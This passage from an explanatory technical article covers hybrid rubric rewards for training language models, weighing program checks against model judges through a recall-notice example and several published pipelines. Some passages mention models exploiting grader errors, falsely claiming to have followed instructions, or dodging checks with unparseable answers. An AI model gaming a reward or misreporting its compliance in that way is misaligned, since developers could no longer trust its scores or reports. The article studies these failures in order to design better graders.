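# Hybrid rubric rewards: scoring one response with programs and model judges

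## What a hybrid rubric reward is

A hybrid rubric reward is a single score for a language model's response that combines results from two kinds of grader. Programs check what code can verify, such as a word limit or a sum of money, and a second language model assesses qualities that require reading the response, such as tone. Developers use the score to rank models, but mainly to train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

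The rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Each criterion is a rubric item and carries a weight that reflects its importance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, define the reward as a weighted average. If item 1 has weight w₁ and the response earns the score s₁ on it, and so on up to item k, then

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

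Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven items and one with twenty. In their experiments, a language model produced every score, but the formula works just as well when code produces some of them, as in a hybrid reward.

A program check is a deterministic test of an item, such as an exact match, a count, a run of the response's code against test cases, or a symbolic comparison of two formulas. A model judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the response and the item, and judges whether, or how fully, the response meets the item. Many judges can give half marks, scoring 0, 0.5 or 1.

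### A recall notice with five items

Suppose a retailer asks a model for a notice to customers about a faulty product. The notice must be no longer than 120 words, name the date 14 March and state a total refund of 48.60 euros. It should also sound calm and apologetic, and give a clear reason for the recall.

A program can count the words and search for the date. Checking the refund takes one more step, because a notice may mention several amounts (the price, the postage, the total) and may write them in several ways. An extractor, a language model that only copies a value out of the response, returns the figure that the notice presents as the total. A program then compares that figure with 48.60. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, hide the target from the extractor because it might otherwise copy the right figure from its instructions.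 The model judge scores tone and clarity.

Of three responses, P passes every program item but gets only half marks from the judge. Q's only fault is that it states the wrong total, and R's is that it is 131 words long.

| Rubric item | Grader | Weight | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names 14 March | program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund total of 48.60 euros | extractor, then program | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
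| Calm, apologetic tone | model judge | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear reason for the recall | model judge | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

For P the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, out of a possible 10. R wins even though it breaks an explicit limit, because the limit has the smallest weight. Whether R should win depends on the retailer, since eleven extra words do no harm on a web page but may not fit on a printed card. A weighted average lets a high score on one item offset a failure on another. Other rules for combining the same scores, such as a gate that cancels the reward when a required item fails, produce a different order.

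### From a score to a training update

Most of the work on hybrid rewards trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with each other. These answers form a response group. Yu and colleagues sample eight per prompt; Gunjal and colleagues sample sixteen. What drives the update is each response's advantage, its standing relative to the group:

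advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If P, Q and R form a group of three, their rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.082. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0 for P, about −1.22 for Q and about +1.22 for R. The update makes R's text more probable and Q's less probable, and P contributes nothing. Every word in a response gets the same advantage, so Q's apology gets −1.22 even though the judge gave it full marks.

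Only score differences within the group affect training. If all three notices had scored 0.9, every deviation from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of pass-or-fail rewards, because all the responses to a very easy or very hard problem tend to get the same verdict, and training stalls. A model judge can break such ties by giving partial credit.

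Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Rewards of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 also yield advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so a tiny difference in a judge's marks can push the model as hard as a wrong refund. Some developers subtract the group's mean but leave out the division, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

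### What each grader misses

No program can tell whether a notice sounds apologetic. A search for "sorry" would pass a sarcastic notice that contains the word and fail one that opens with "we deeply regret". Grading the recall notices on the three program items alone gives P 1.0, R about 0.83 and Q 0.5, so training would favour P despite its mediocre tone and muddled explanation.

Programs also make mistakes on items that seem well suited to them. Tao and colleagues took 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, collected 750 responses from three models, and scored them with several graders. The strictest rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones. It therefore produced many false negatives (credit refused to a response that deserves it) and almost no false positives (credit given to a response that does not). The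 best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. A reward model (a network trained on comparisons between responses to output a quality score) accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at its most lenient threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. These percentages do not apply to rubric judges, which are not reward models, but the trade-off is similar because a learned grader can recognise a good answer in an unfamiliar form but is easier to fool.

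Wolfe's overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, reports that model judges prefer longer responses and text they wrote themselves, and that they are poor at grading answers to problems they can't solve. Judges are also unreliable at counting words and finding keywords. On the two judged items alone, Q and R tie for first at 1.0 and P gets 0.5, even though Q promises customers the wrong refund. If the judge scored all five items, Q would lose its tie for first only if the judge caught the wrong total. If the judge miscounted R's 131 words and passed R on length, R's score would rise from 0.9 to 1.0.

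Mistakes of this kind matter more in training than in testing. Yu and colleagues observe that a faulty grader adds noise to an evaluation of a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new responses and learns to produce more of whatever the grader rewards, so a systematic mistake becomes an incentive. This is the main argument for using a program wherever one can do the grading, though it doesn't help with items that no program can grade.

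### From coded constraints to item-by-item grading

Coded checks were first used in instruction following to test models. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit or a required keyword. In 2024 the developers of Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, began using such checks in training, as part of a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) judge the resulting gain in instruction following limited, and note that Tülu 3 dealt only with hard constraints, which simple rules can check. The reward did not cover soft constraints such as style, which a reader has to judge.

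Wolfe traces rubrics to prompts for model judges that became steadily more detailed, until each test question had its own list of criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, physicians wrote the list for each conversation. Gunjal and colleagues then used such lists for training. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 items per prompt with a reference answer in view, and a cheaper model graded the responses. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave each response one overall mark. That variant showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark, rather than taking a weighted average of item scores. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A developer who wants to include program results has a reason to accept that brittleness,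 because they can easily be added to separate item scores.

The same paper observes that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one item, of weight 1, whose test is a match with the known answer. Seen this way, the choice between a program and a judge no longer has to cover a whole task. It can fall differently for each item, a decision known as routing. Five pipelines from 2025 and 2026 work out versions of this idea, and they differ at almost every later step:

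- RLCF, short for reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) and has a judge mark every checklist item from 0 to 100, averages in a program's verdict where code can test the item, and trains on pairs of better and worse responses instead of response groups.
- VerIF, by Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University, checks length, format and keywords with code, asks a reasoning model whether the response meets all the other constraints, and averages the two verdicts.
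- HERO, by Tao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lets a program's verdict on a mathematical answer fix the range within which a reward model's score may move.
- RLR3, by Yu and colleagues at Huawei, grades answers to questions about images by sending each rubric item either to an extractor and a program or to a model judge, and cancels the reward when an essential item fails.
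- The prompt-level specification framework, by Weng and colleagues at Fudan University and China Telecom, writes the rubric and the program checks from the prompt alone before training starts, and later combines both results with a judge's overall mark.

HERO fits the definition loosely, since it has no written rubric and its second scorer is a reward model. It still belongs with the others because it raises the same problem of combining a pass-or-fail verdict with a graded score.

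### Laboratory practice

Technical reports from several Chinese laboratories describe both programmatic and rubric-based rewards. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* comes closest to item-level routing. For training on complex instructions, Moonshot uses a code interpreter to check requirements with verifiable outputs, such as length, and a model judge to check requirements that take some understanding. It also checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 itself compares pairs of its own responses against a set of rubrics. Moonshot keeps training K2's judging ability on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that accuracy will carry over to the subjective tasks.

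Other systems mostly choose between programs and judges by task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) combines programmatic tools with a model judge to check whether answers in mathematics, coding and logic are correct. For helpfulness and safety, it relies on a judge with detailed rubrics and reference answers. Its successor report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), names a verifier for each family of training tasks and lists rubric-based judging for knowledge work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases only for tasks that are easy to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek replaced its conventional reward models with the model being trained, which grades responses against rubrics and improves at both grading and writing through reinforcement learning. A division like DeepSeek's assigns mathematics problems to programs and essays to a judge, so the recall notice, which needs both,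 doesn't fit clearly into either group.

Academic researchers have also divided rewards by task. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues used verifiable rewards for closed-form problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The mixture beat either reward alone. This result supports training on both kinds of task, but the experiment did not test whether both kinds of grader should score the same response.

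These reports sometimes call a reward "verifiable" even when a language model, rather than a program, does the checking. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the section on verifiable rewards covers code, which runs against test cases in a sandbox, and science and mathematics answers, which a language model compares with a reference answer under strict written instructions. Under the definitions used here, that language model is a model judge.

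## Deciding which items go to a program

A training set holds thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric, so nobody routes the items by hand. A language model usually routes them before training begins, and developers guide its choices through their instructions. HERO has no rubric, so it has no items to route. The other four pipelines differ mainly in how much they let the model decide.

### Four routing procedures

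RLCF, the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, gives the model the most discretion and the strongest warning against using code. The model sees one checklist item at a time and either writes a short Python function or passes the item on. It may write the function only if the code will verify the requirement exactly. In practice, this limits code to checks of syntax and format, such as punctuation, the number of paragraphs, or a required keyword. To make declining easy, the instructions recommend deferring 95% of the time to a cheap and reliable human expert, although a model judge actually does the scoring.

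This caution makes sense because a bad program corrupts half of an item's averaged score, while an item without a program still gets a score from RLCF's judge. Even so, one of the two worked examples in the instructions uses an approximate check. It asks whether a text contains any Arabic, and the sample answer is a function that looks for characters from the Arabic Unicode blocks. Persian and Urdu use the same blocks, so a Persian sentence would pass.

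VerIF sends length, format and keyword constraints to code and everything else to the judge. This rule is predictable and easy to audit, but constraints of the same type can need different checks. "Format" covers bullet points, which a program can find, and hierarchical structures, which it can't easily verify. For this reason, Peng and colleagues' appendix counts format as soft, although their main text lists it among the hard constraints. When they later prepared data for a smaller judge, they had a model sort constraints individually by whether simple lexical rules could verify each one.

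In RLR3, the models that write the rubric also decide which items go to a program. Each item can have a verifier tag, which names one of six programs for comparing text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes in an image, or points in an image. The rubric writer is given only the tags allowed for the task, such as the text tag for reading text in an image, or the box or point tag for locating an object. An item without a tag goes to the judge. To tag an item, the writer must also supply a target value in a form that the program accepts, which makes vague items harder to tag.

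The short list lacks a word counter, which is a drawback. Yu and colleagues also found that a correct tag was not enough. The single model that serves as both extractor and judge chose the right path and verifier with only 82.0% accuracy before they trained it on example gradings, which raised its accuracy to 100%.

Weng and colleagues use separate branches of a pipeline instead of routing rubric items. One branch writes the rubric, while another extracts explicit hard constraints of eleven permitted types from the prompt. These types include counts of words, paragraphs and sentences, required and forbidden words, opening and closing text, and punctuation rules. If the prompt has no such constraint, the second branch returns nothing.

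The separation is useful because the instructions for the rubric writer discourage items that nearly every decent response satisfies, and they name format and language as examples. The finished rubric therefore probably contains few items that a program could check. The extraction branch picks up such constraints whether or not they help to rank good responses, but it extracts only what the user stated explicitly. If someone asks for 15% of 324 euros, a program could check the answer, 48.60, but the branch can't extract that figure because it isn't in the prompt. A requirement can also enter both branches, and then both graders score it.

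### A value, not a verdict

RLR3's restrictions are meant to ensure that a program checks only values the extractor found in the response, never judgments the extractor made.

Suppose an image shows a man in a red hat standing to the left of a bicycle, and a rubric item checks whether the response describes this correctly. A rubric writer could phrase the item as true or false, set the target to "true" and attach the expression verifier. During scoring, the extractor model judges the description correct and outputs "true", and the program confirms that this matches the target. Although the item is assigned to a program, the model makes all the judgments that matter, such as whether "scarlet cap" counts as a red hat or "beside the bike" is close enough, and the program would accept any mistake the model made.

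The disguise also defeats RLR3's other safeguards. Hiding the target from the extractor is pointless when the target is almost always "true". The correct description has to go in the item's wording instead, which the extractor can read and which RLR3 otherwise keeps free of answers. Partial credit is also lost, because a judge could give half marks to a response that gets the hat right and the position wrong, but comparing "true" with "false" allows only full marks or none. Yu and colleagues give this example as one that their task-specific lists rule out.

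In one test, following this rule kept a response from getting credit for an answer it never gave. The question asked which component of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named it, and added that the exact label depended on the diagram. The judge had the answer, "boiler", and gave full credit because the description fitted. The extractor, which only had to copy the name given in the response, found none, so the program returned 0.

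Giving full credit here during training would reward the model for not committing to an answer, even though a lenient teacher might agree with the judge. The extractor also accepted some of these responses, but fewer than the judge did in the same tests.

### A pilot test of code and judges

Peng and colleagues tested the division between code and judge before they trained anything. They used IFBench (not the later benchmark of the same name), in which each question has an instruction and two responses, and the grader must pick the response that follows the instruction better. The worse response breaks only length, format or keyword constraints in a hard pair, and only style or content constraints in a soft pair. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

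| Method | Hard pairs | Soft pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Judge only, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Judge only, QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Most of these results fall below the 50 that random guessing would score, probably because of ties. A grader that passes or fails both responses hasn't picked the better one, and the benchmark presumably counts that as a miss. If so, the 13.2 for code on soft pairs means that the programs mostly couldn't tell the two responses apart. The test measures whether a grader scores the better response higher, which training also requires.

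The combination matches the better grader in each column, which is the simplest argument for routing. The overall column depends on the mix of pairs, and the figures imply that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them were hard, which favors code. In the training set that Peng and colleagues built, 77.7% of the constraints are soft, according to the appendix. If the hard and soft columns were reweighted to that mix, the combination would still lead with about 51, but QwQ alone, at about 44, would overtake code alone, at about 24.

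Judges did especially badly on length and keywords, and Peng and colleagues suspect a general weakness at counting. A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that need not line up with words or letters. Unless it writes out a tally, it has to estimate, and an estimate can separate 60 words from 131 but is too rough to reliably separate 118 from 123. Working through the problem in writing seems to help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat the larger Qwen model by about 12 points on hard pairs but by only 3 on soft ones. Both judges are old by 2026 standards, and a newer one would probably narrow the gap, but a program would still count words faster and more cheaply.

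### What a wrong route costs

When a program scores a semantic item, it tests a crude proxy. In the instructions for their extraction model, Weng and colleagues warn about prompts such as a request to discuss how "ABCDF" relates to climate policy, which could wrongly be turned into a check for that string. The check would pass an essay that mentions the term once and then ignores it, and fail a good essay that writes the name out in full. The instructions also exclude from extraction words such as "professional" and "concise", and preferences that begin with "preferably".

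Papers disagree about whether a program should check a response's language. Weng and colleagues allow a program to test whether a response is in Spanish, using the script and common words as clues. Peng and colleagues, in their sorting instructions, list language among the properties that need semantic understanding. An example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* supports using a judge. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the checklist asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate. Code gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

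When a countable item goes to the judge, the score becomes noisy. Weng and colleagues measured this on 100 prompts with explicit constraints, chosen so that some responses met more of the constraints than others. They took 16 responses to each prompt and scored every set ten times, with and without the programs. Using the programs raised the share of scoring runs in which the top-ranked response satisfied all the coded constraints from 48.0% to 69.5%. It also reduced the share of cases in which a response that met fewer constraints outranked one that met more, from 14.8% to 3.1%.

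Some of that improvement is built in, because the programs added to the reward were also used to measure the improvement. A third measure, how often a response's advantage changes sign between repeated scorings, doesn't use the programs as the standard. When the sign changes, training would encourage a text on one scoring and discourage the same text on another. This happened 18.6% of the time without programs and 11.8% with them. Any deterministic component would make the score somewhat more consistent, but the programs also measure something the user asked for.

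A crude proxy's mistakes are worse than a judge's noise because they are systematic, while noise partly averages out over many responses. RLCF's developers make a similar argument, citing earlier work in which false positives often harmed reinforcement learning more than false negatives did. This reasoning favours sending doubtful items to the judge, but it weakens if the judge's miscounts are also systematic, for instance if it regularly lets long responses pass.

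Benchmark designers can avoid choosing between programs and model judges by changing the tasks. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on 100 long office jobs and grade every rubric item with code. To make this possible, they removed subjective requirements they couldn't evaluate reliably. Developers of a general assistant don't have that option, because users will still make requests with subjective requirements, such as a letter that sounds apologetic.

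### Items that need both graders

The rubric item "Cites at least three relevant studies" requires both a count and a judgment of relevance. A program alone would count every citation, relevant or not, and a model judge alone would have to do the counting as well as assess relevance.

Splitting the requirement into two items gives each part a suitable grader but changes what is being graded. An extractor lists the cited studies and a program checks that there are at least three, while the judge decides whether they are relevant. A response that cites five studies, three of them relevant, meets the original item, but the judge may give it only half marks for relevance because two studies are off topic. A response that cites three studies, only one of them relevant, fails the original item, but it passes the count and may also get half marks for relevance. If so, with equal weights, both responses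 score 0.75.

Splitting the item study by study preserves its meaning. The extractor lists the studies, the judge marks each one as relevant or not, and a program counts the relevant ones and compares the total with three. The response with five citations now passes and the other fails. Under RLR3's boundary rule, this is still a judged item because the program is adding up a model's verdicts, and its score is no more reliable than those verdicts.

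Other mixed items divide more cleanly. Weng and colleagues do not give a program a 60-word limit on the introduction, because the program would first have to find the introduction. An extractor could copy out the introduction, and a program could then count its words. This follows the boundary rule, because the introduction is text found in the response.

Sometimes splitting an item between a program and a judge isn't worth the trouble. RLCF's instructions give the example of a course plan that must include two mid-term exams and a final exam. They assign the whole item to the judge because there are many valid ways to describe the exams. The judge should be able to count the exams without help, and a program couldn't reliably recognize all the possible descriptions.

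It is easier to avoid bundled items when writing the rubric. The RLCF paper compares two ways of producing checklists. In one, a model wrote the checklist directly from the instruction. In the other, it first saw responses of varying quality and then listed the ways they could fail. On 50 instructions reviewed by hand, the lists of failures scored 90.0 for keeping each item to a single point, against 68.0 for the direct lists. When GPT-4o rated a set of 500, both methods scored about 99. The sets differ, so this is only loose evidence that a model may overlook bundled items that a person would notice.

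Yu and colleagues want one key point per item, but they also tell their rubric writers not to break points down too finely or count anything twice. If an item is split into three and each part keeps the original weight, its influence on the reward triples, so whoever splits an item should also divide its weight.

### How many items a program can take

The share of items that a program can check depends heavily on the prompts. Yu and colleagues trained RLR3's grading model on 58,224 items from 18,251 examples. Of these items, 61.1% use a verifier, and 85.3% of the examples have at least one such item. The examples are questions about images, many of them mathematical, from collections chosen partly because the answers are known, so the share would be far lower for prompts that ask for letters or essays.

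For written instructions, the best figures come from VerInstruct, the training set built for VerIF. Peng and colleagues deliberately made it heavy on constraints. They took existing instructions with responses and added constraints that the responses already met, until the average prompt had 6.2. They class 22.3% of these as hard, or about 1.4 per prompt. Weng and colleagues ran their own extraction on about 5,000 of the prompts and found 8,887 checkable constraints, or 1.78 per prompt.

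The difference is partly one of definition. Paragraph counts and required openings make up 40% of what Weng and colleagues extracted. Judging by their appendix, Peng and colleagues would probably class many of these as format, and therefore as soft. Required words or phrases make up another 31%, and word limits make up only 7%. Weng and colleagues also trained on about 5,000 writing prompts, where they rely mainly on model scoring.

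All these figures are unweighted counts of items. A program that checks one item in five may determine most of the reward if that item carries most of the weight, or very little of it if the item is a minor point of format.

### Routing the recall notice

The five items of the recall notice already have their graders; the table gives the reason for each.

| Rubric item | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
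| At most 120 words | program | Counting is exact, and a judge's estimate is least reliable near the limit |
| Names 14 March | program | A date has few accepted spellings, and any mention satisfies the item |
| Refund total of 48.60 euros | extractor, then program | The target is exact, but finding the total among several amounts takes reading |
| Calm, apologetic tone | model judge | The response contains no value to extract, and a list of polite words would be a crude proxy |
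| Clear reason for the recall | model judge | A reason can take many forms, and clarity depends on the reader |

Programs score three of the five items, which carry 6 of the 10 points. The four procedures would not all produce this table. RLR3 would have to leave the word limit to its judge, because its library has no word counter and its extractor can't copy a number that isn't in the notice. Weng and colleagues' extraction branch would pick up the word limit, but it might treat the refund as a required string. A notice that gave 48.60 euros as the product's price and a different sum as the refund would then pass the check.

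RLCF's model would probably write code for the word limit but not for the refund. It might or might not write code for the date, which resembles a mandatory keyword but has more than one valid spelling. In VerIF, the refund would go to code if the sorting model classified it as a keyword and to the judge if it classified it as content.

The wording of an item can change how it should be scored. If the retailer needs 14 March to appear as the last day for returns, searching for the date is not enough, because the search would also pass a notice that gives 14 March as the day of manufacture. Like the refund, the item then needs an extractor to copy the return deadline and a program to compare it with the target. A judge should still score the reason for the recall even if the retailer specifies the defect, because the judge can compare the explanation with a reference but the notice may describe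 the same defect in different words.

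## Building the program checks

A program check reads something from the response and compares it with a target, and either step can go wrong. The recall notice needs a word count, a search for a date and a test of a sum of money. The obvious first version of each check fails some correct notices or passes some wrong ones.

### Counting words and matching strings

Weng and colleagues give their code-writing model a set of short Python functions to imitate. One of these, a word counter, looks for runs of letters, allows hyphens and apostrophes inside a word, and adds any Chinese characters, but it ignores numbers written in digits. In "a total refund of 48.60 euros on 14 March" it finds seven words where a word processor finds nine, so a notice of 123 words would meet the 120-word limit if three of them were such numbers. The counter can also overcount, because it recognizes only straight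 apostrophes and treats "we’re", with a curly one, as two words.

The sentence counter splits the text at every full stop, which turns "The refund is 48.60 euros." into two sentences. The test for numbered steps passes if even one line starts with a number and a full stop. The test for English requires at least twenty Latin letters, two matches from a list of twelve common words, and no characters from scripts such as Chinese or Cyrillic. The list includes "on" and "as", which are also French words, so a notice in French can pass.

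A capable model might improve on these examples, but it is instructed to pick the nearest one and change only details such as the number or the keyword. These problems don't justify giving the word limit back to a judge, because the program's mistakes are visible in its code. A developer can fix them by deciding what counts as a word (anything between two spaces, say) and testing the function on notices of 119, 120 and 121 words.

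Dates need a little more work because "14 March", "March 14" and "14/03" are different strings for the same date. In RLR3, Yu and colleagues use a time verifier that takes each date and its format, converts both dates to date objects and tests whether they are equal. The rubric supplies the target's format, and the extractor supplies the response's. "14/03" is unambiguous because there is no fourteenth month, but if the target were 4 March, a notice with "04/03" would pass or fail depending on whether the extractor read the day or the month first.

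### Comparing numbers and formulas

Rounding can make two correct calculations differ in the last digit, so numeric checks usually accept a small difference. The grader in AReaL, an open-source training system from inclusionAI, accepts a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. For a refund of 48.60 euros that is about half a cent, so 48.61 fails. The margin grows with the amount, so a one-cent error passes from about 100 euros upward, and a 48-cent error passes at 4,860 euros. According to a comment in the code, the tolerance significantly affects results for one arithmetic data set.

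For money, it is safer to convert both amounts to whole cents and require them to be equal. Physics answers need more tolerance. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of textbook and olympiad physics problems, lets its judge accept answers within about 2% when a problem asks for an estimate. The same tolerance on the refund would accept any amount from about 47.63 to 49.57 euros.

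Formulas need a symbolic comparison because equal expressions can be written differently, such as x(x + 2) and x² + 2x. Math-Verify is an open-source tool that recurs in this literature. According to its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, it extracts the answer, converts it to a common form in SymPy (a Python library for algebra), and compares it with the reference. One way to compare two expressions is to subtract one from the other, simplify, and check whether the result is zero.

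Most of the difficulty is in the conversion. A formula may be written as typeset mathematics or as plain text, so AReaL's grader has three parsers to try on each expression. Argument order can matter too. According to a comment in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, the reference answer must come first. A symbolic equality check can also be too lenient. RLR3's expression verifier treats 2/3 and 4/6 as equal, so an item that asks for a fraction in lowest terms would need a separate test of how the fraction is written.

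StudyBench sorts its reference answers into nine types, including numbers, equations, intervals, multiple-choice letters and short phrases, and applies a different rule to each. Some answers have several parts. One exercise requires a force and the angle at which it is greatest, and its record lists the type of each part so the program can check them separately.

### Running the response's own code

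If the response is a program, the check can run it. Suppose the retailer had asked for a function that adds the price and the postage. A unit test calls the function with 45.00 and 3.60 and compares the output with 48.60. A function that always returns 48.60 would pass this test, so developers write several, including cases such as free postage.

The code comes from a model still in training and may loop forever or delete files. The grader therefore runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the network or other files, and stops it after a time limit. If the limit is too short, correct but slow code fails.

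Model-written checks need similar precautions. Weng and colleagues recommend a sandbox, restricted permissions and auditing for their generated checkers before deployment.

### Generating and testing the checkers

Weng and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts, too many to write the checkers by hand. The extraction branch first collects a prompt's constraints, all from its fixed list of types, and a second step turns each one into a Python function that returns true or false. The code-writing model receives the constraints without the rest of the prompt, which makes it less likely that instructions in a malicious prompt will be turned into code. Some risk remains because the extracted constraints keep as much of the user's wording as possible.

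The functions may not use external libraries. When a constraint is too vague to test reliably, the code-writing model must write the weakest check that is still faithful to it, so the pipeline leans towards false positives in doubtful cases.

Weng and colleagues then run each new checker once on a test prompt and response. If the code does not compile, raises an error or exceeds the time limit, the model rewrites it, up to three times. They discard a checker that still fails. If a prompt has no working checker left, they omit the code score and renormalize the remaining scores, so that it does not count as a zero.

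The trial run shows only that the code runs. An incorrect check can still pass, such as the sentence counter that splits 48.60 in two or a function that always returns true. Yu and colleagues partly address this problem for rubric items in general. When they trust the reference answer, they require the model that writes the rubric to confirm that the answer satisfies every essential item, and they presume that any item the answer fails is faulty. This can expose checks that are too strict, but a developer also needs responses that should fail to find checks that are too lenient.

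A checker that passed its trial can still crash during training on a response unlike the one used to test it. Weng and colleagues retry the checker and, if it keeps crashing or timing out, count the item as failed. Software faults therefore produce false negatives. For example, a 110-word notice that meets the length requirement can get 0 for length because the word counter timed out.

The damage depends on which responses trigger the fault. If the checker crashes on all sixteen responses to a prompt, the check can't distinguish between them, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the shared penalty. If it crashes only on responses that contain a table, those responses score lower, and training unintentionally teaches the model to use fewer tables.

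CAMEL-AI's verifier returns a separate error status when it cannot parse an expression, so the training code could skip the item instead of failing it. But a model could then avoid a hard check by writing answers that the program cannot parse. The verifier returns the same status whether the reference or the answer is unreadable. Separating the two would help, because an unreadable reference is the developer's mistake and should not lower the response's score, while an unreadable answer may deserve a zero.

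### Correct answers that the rules reject

Checkers reject many correct answers even when they run without errors. Tao and colleagues compared three rule-based checkers and a language model trained to compare answers. Results for the strictest and the best rule-based checkers are in the first section. Two of the tools come from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted |
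|---|---|---|
| verl, math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| verl, math_verify | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| General-verifier (a trained model) | 49.5% | 6.3% |

The published rates imply that about 387 of the 750 responses were correct. The strictest tool accepted roughly 39 of them and one incorrect response. Two of the tools are called math_verify, yet one accepted nearly twice as many correct answers as the other, so a reader can't tell from the name alone how many correct answers a training run rejected. The better of the two also outperformed the trained model on both measures.

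Most of the examples Tao and colleagues list involve presentation. The strictest tool rejected the correct function f(x) = 2x when the response put it in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics. The Math-Verify library rejected a correct list of ten numbers that the response had reordered and split between two boxes, as well as a formula that used different letters from the reference. All three tools rejected a long list of solutions that OpenAI's o3 model accepted, but Tao and colleagues describe that list as only partly correct, so the tools may have been right.

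The problems in this stress test come from a benchmark introduced with *TinyV* (2025). Half of them were chosen because their complex answer formats tend to produce false negatives. *TinyV* identifies ordinary language, in either the response or the reference, as the main cause of such errors.

The rules do better on more typical material. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular tools on answers to problems from four mathematical training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Over 99% of the answers the tools accepted were correct. On average they accepted 86% of the correct answers, but only 78% on one of the harder sets and less than 60% on a set of general science questions. Some correct answers were missed because of units, since a rule may not recognize "180 minutes" as "3 hours".

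Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the model producing the answers got stronger, because problems that only strong models solve tend to have complicated answers. A checker that is adequate at the start of training may therefore reject a growing share of correct answers as the model improves.

StudyBench reports the lowest recall for rules on a large sample. Chen and colleagues scored 6,720 answers from one model, 24 attempts at each of 280 questions. Their rules accepted 739 and rejected 5,981. The judge model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reviewed the rejected answers and accepted 1,753. The rules' recall was therefore 739 / (739 + 1,753), or 29.65%.

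The calculation treats the judge's verdicts as correct. It also assumes that the judge would have accepted all 739 answers that the rules accepted, which nobody tested because the judge graded only the answers the rules rejected. The rules have perfect precision in this analysis only because of that assumption. If a fifth of the judge's 1,753 acceptances were mistakes, recall would still be low, at about 34.5%. Repeated attempts also affect the result, since one awkwardly written reference can produce up to 24 false negatives.

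The rules and the judge almost always agreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The answers that the rules rejected but the judge accepted were mostly equations, intervals, numbers, multi-part answers and short phrases. Often the response contained a rearranged equation or a different symbol for the same constant.

One fix is to have a model review whatever the rules reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small reasoning model, which raised recall by about 3 points while precision stayed above 98%. When they used the combination as a training reward, the trained model averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared training with rule-based and model verifiers, and found that a strong model verifier mattered most where answers were hard to verify.

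Chen and colleagues use the judge for their leaderboard but only the rules as a training reward, because a model in training might learn to exploit the judge. The training reward therefore still contains the rules' false negatives. If the rules reject every correct answer to a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem, however often it solves it.

### Extracting the refund total

Most of these errors arise because a program has to find and interpret an answer before it can compare anything. An extractor takes over the finding. For the refund item, a plain search for "48.60" can match the purchase price, and it would also miss "48,60 EUR". A safer check could run as follows:

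1. The rubric words the item as "States the total refund in euros" and stores the target, 48.60, separately.
2. The extractor copies every amount that the notice presents as the total refund, with its currency.
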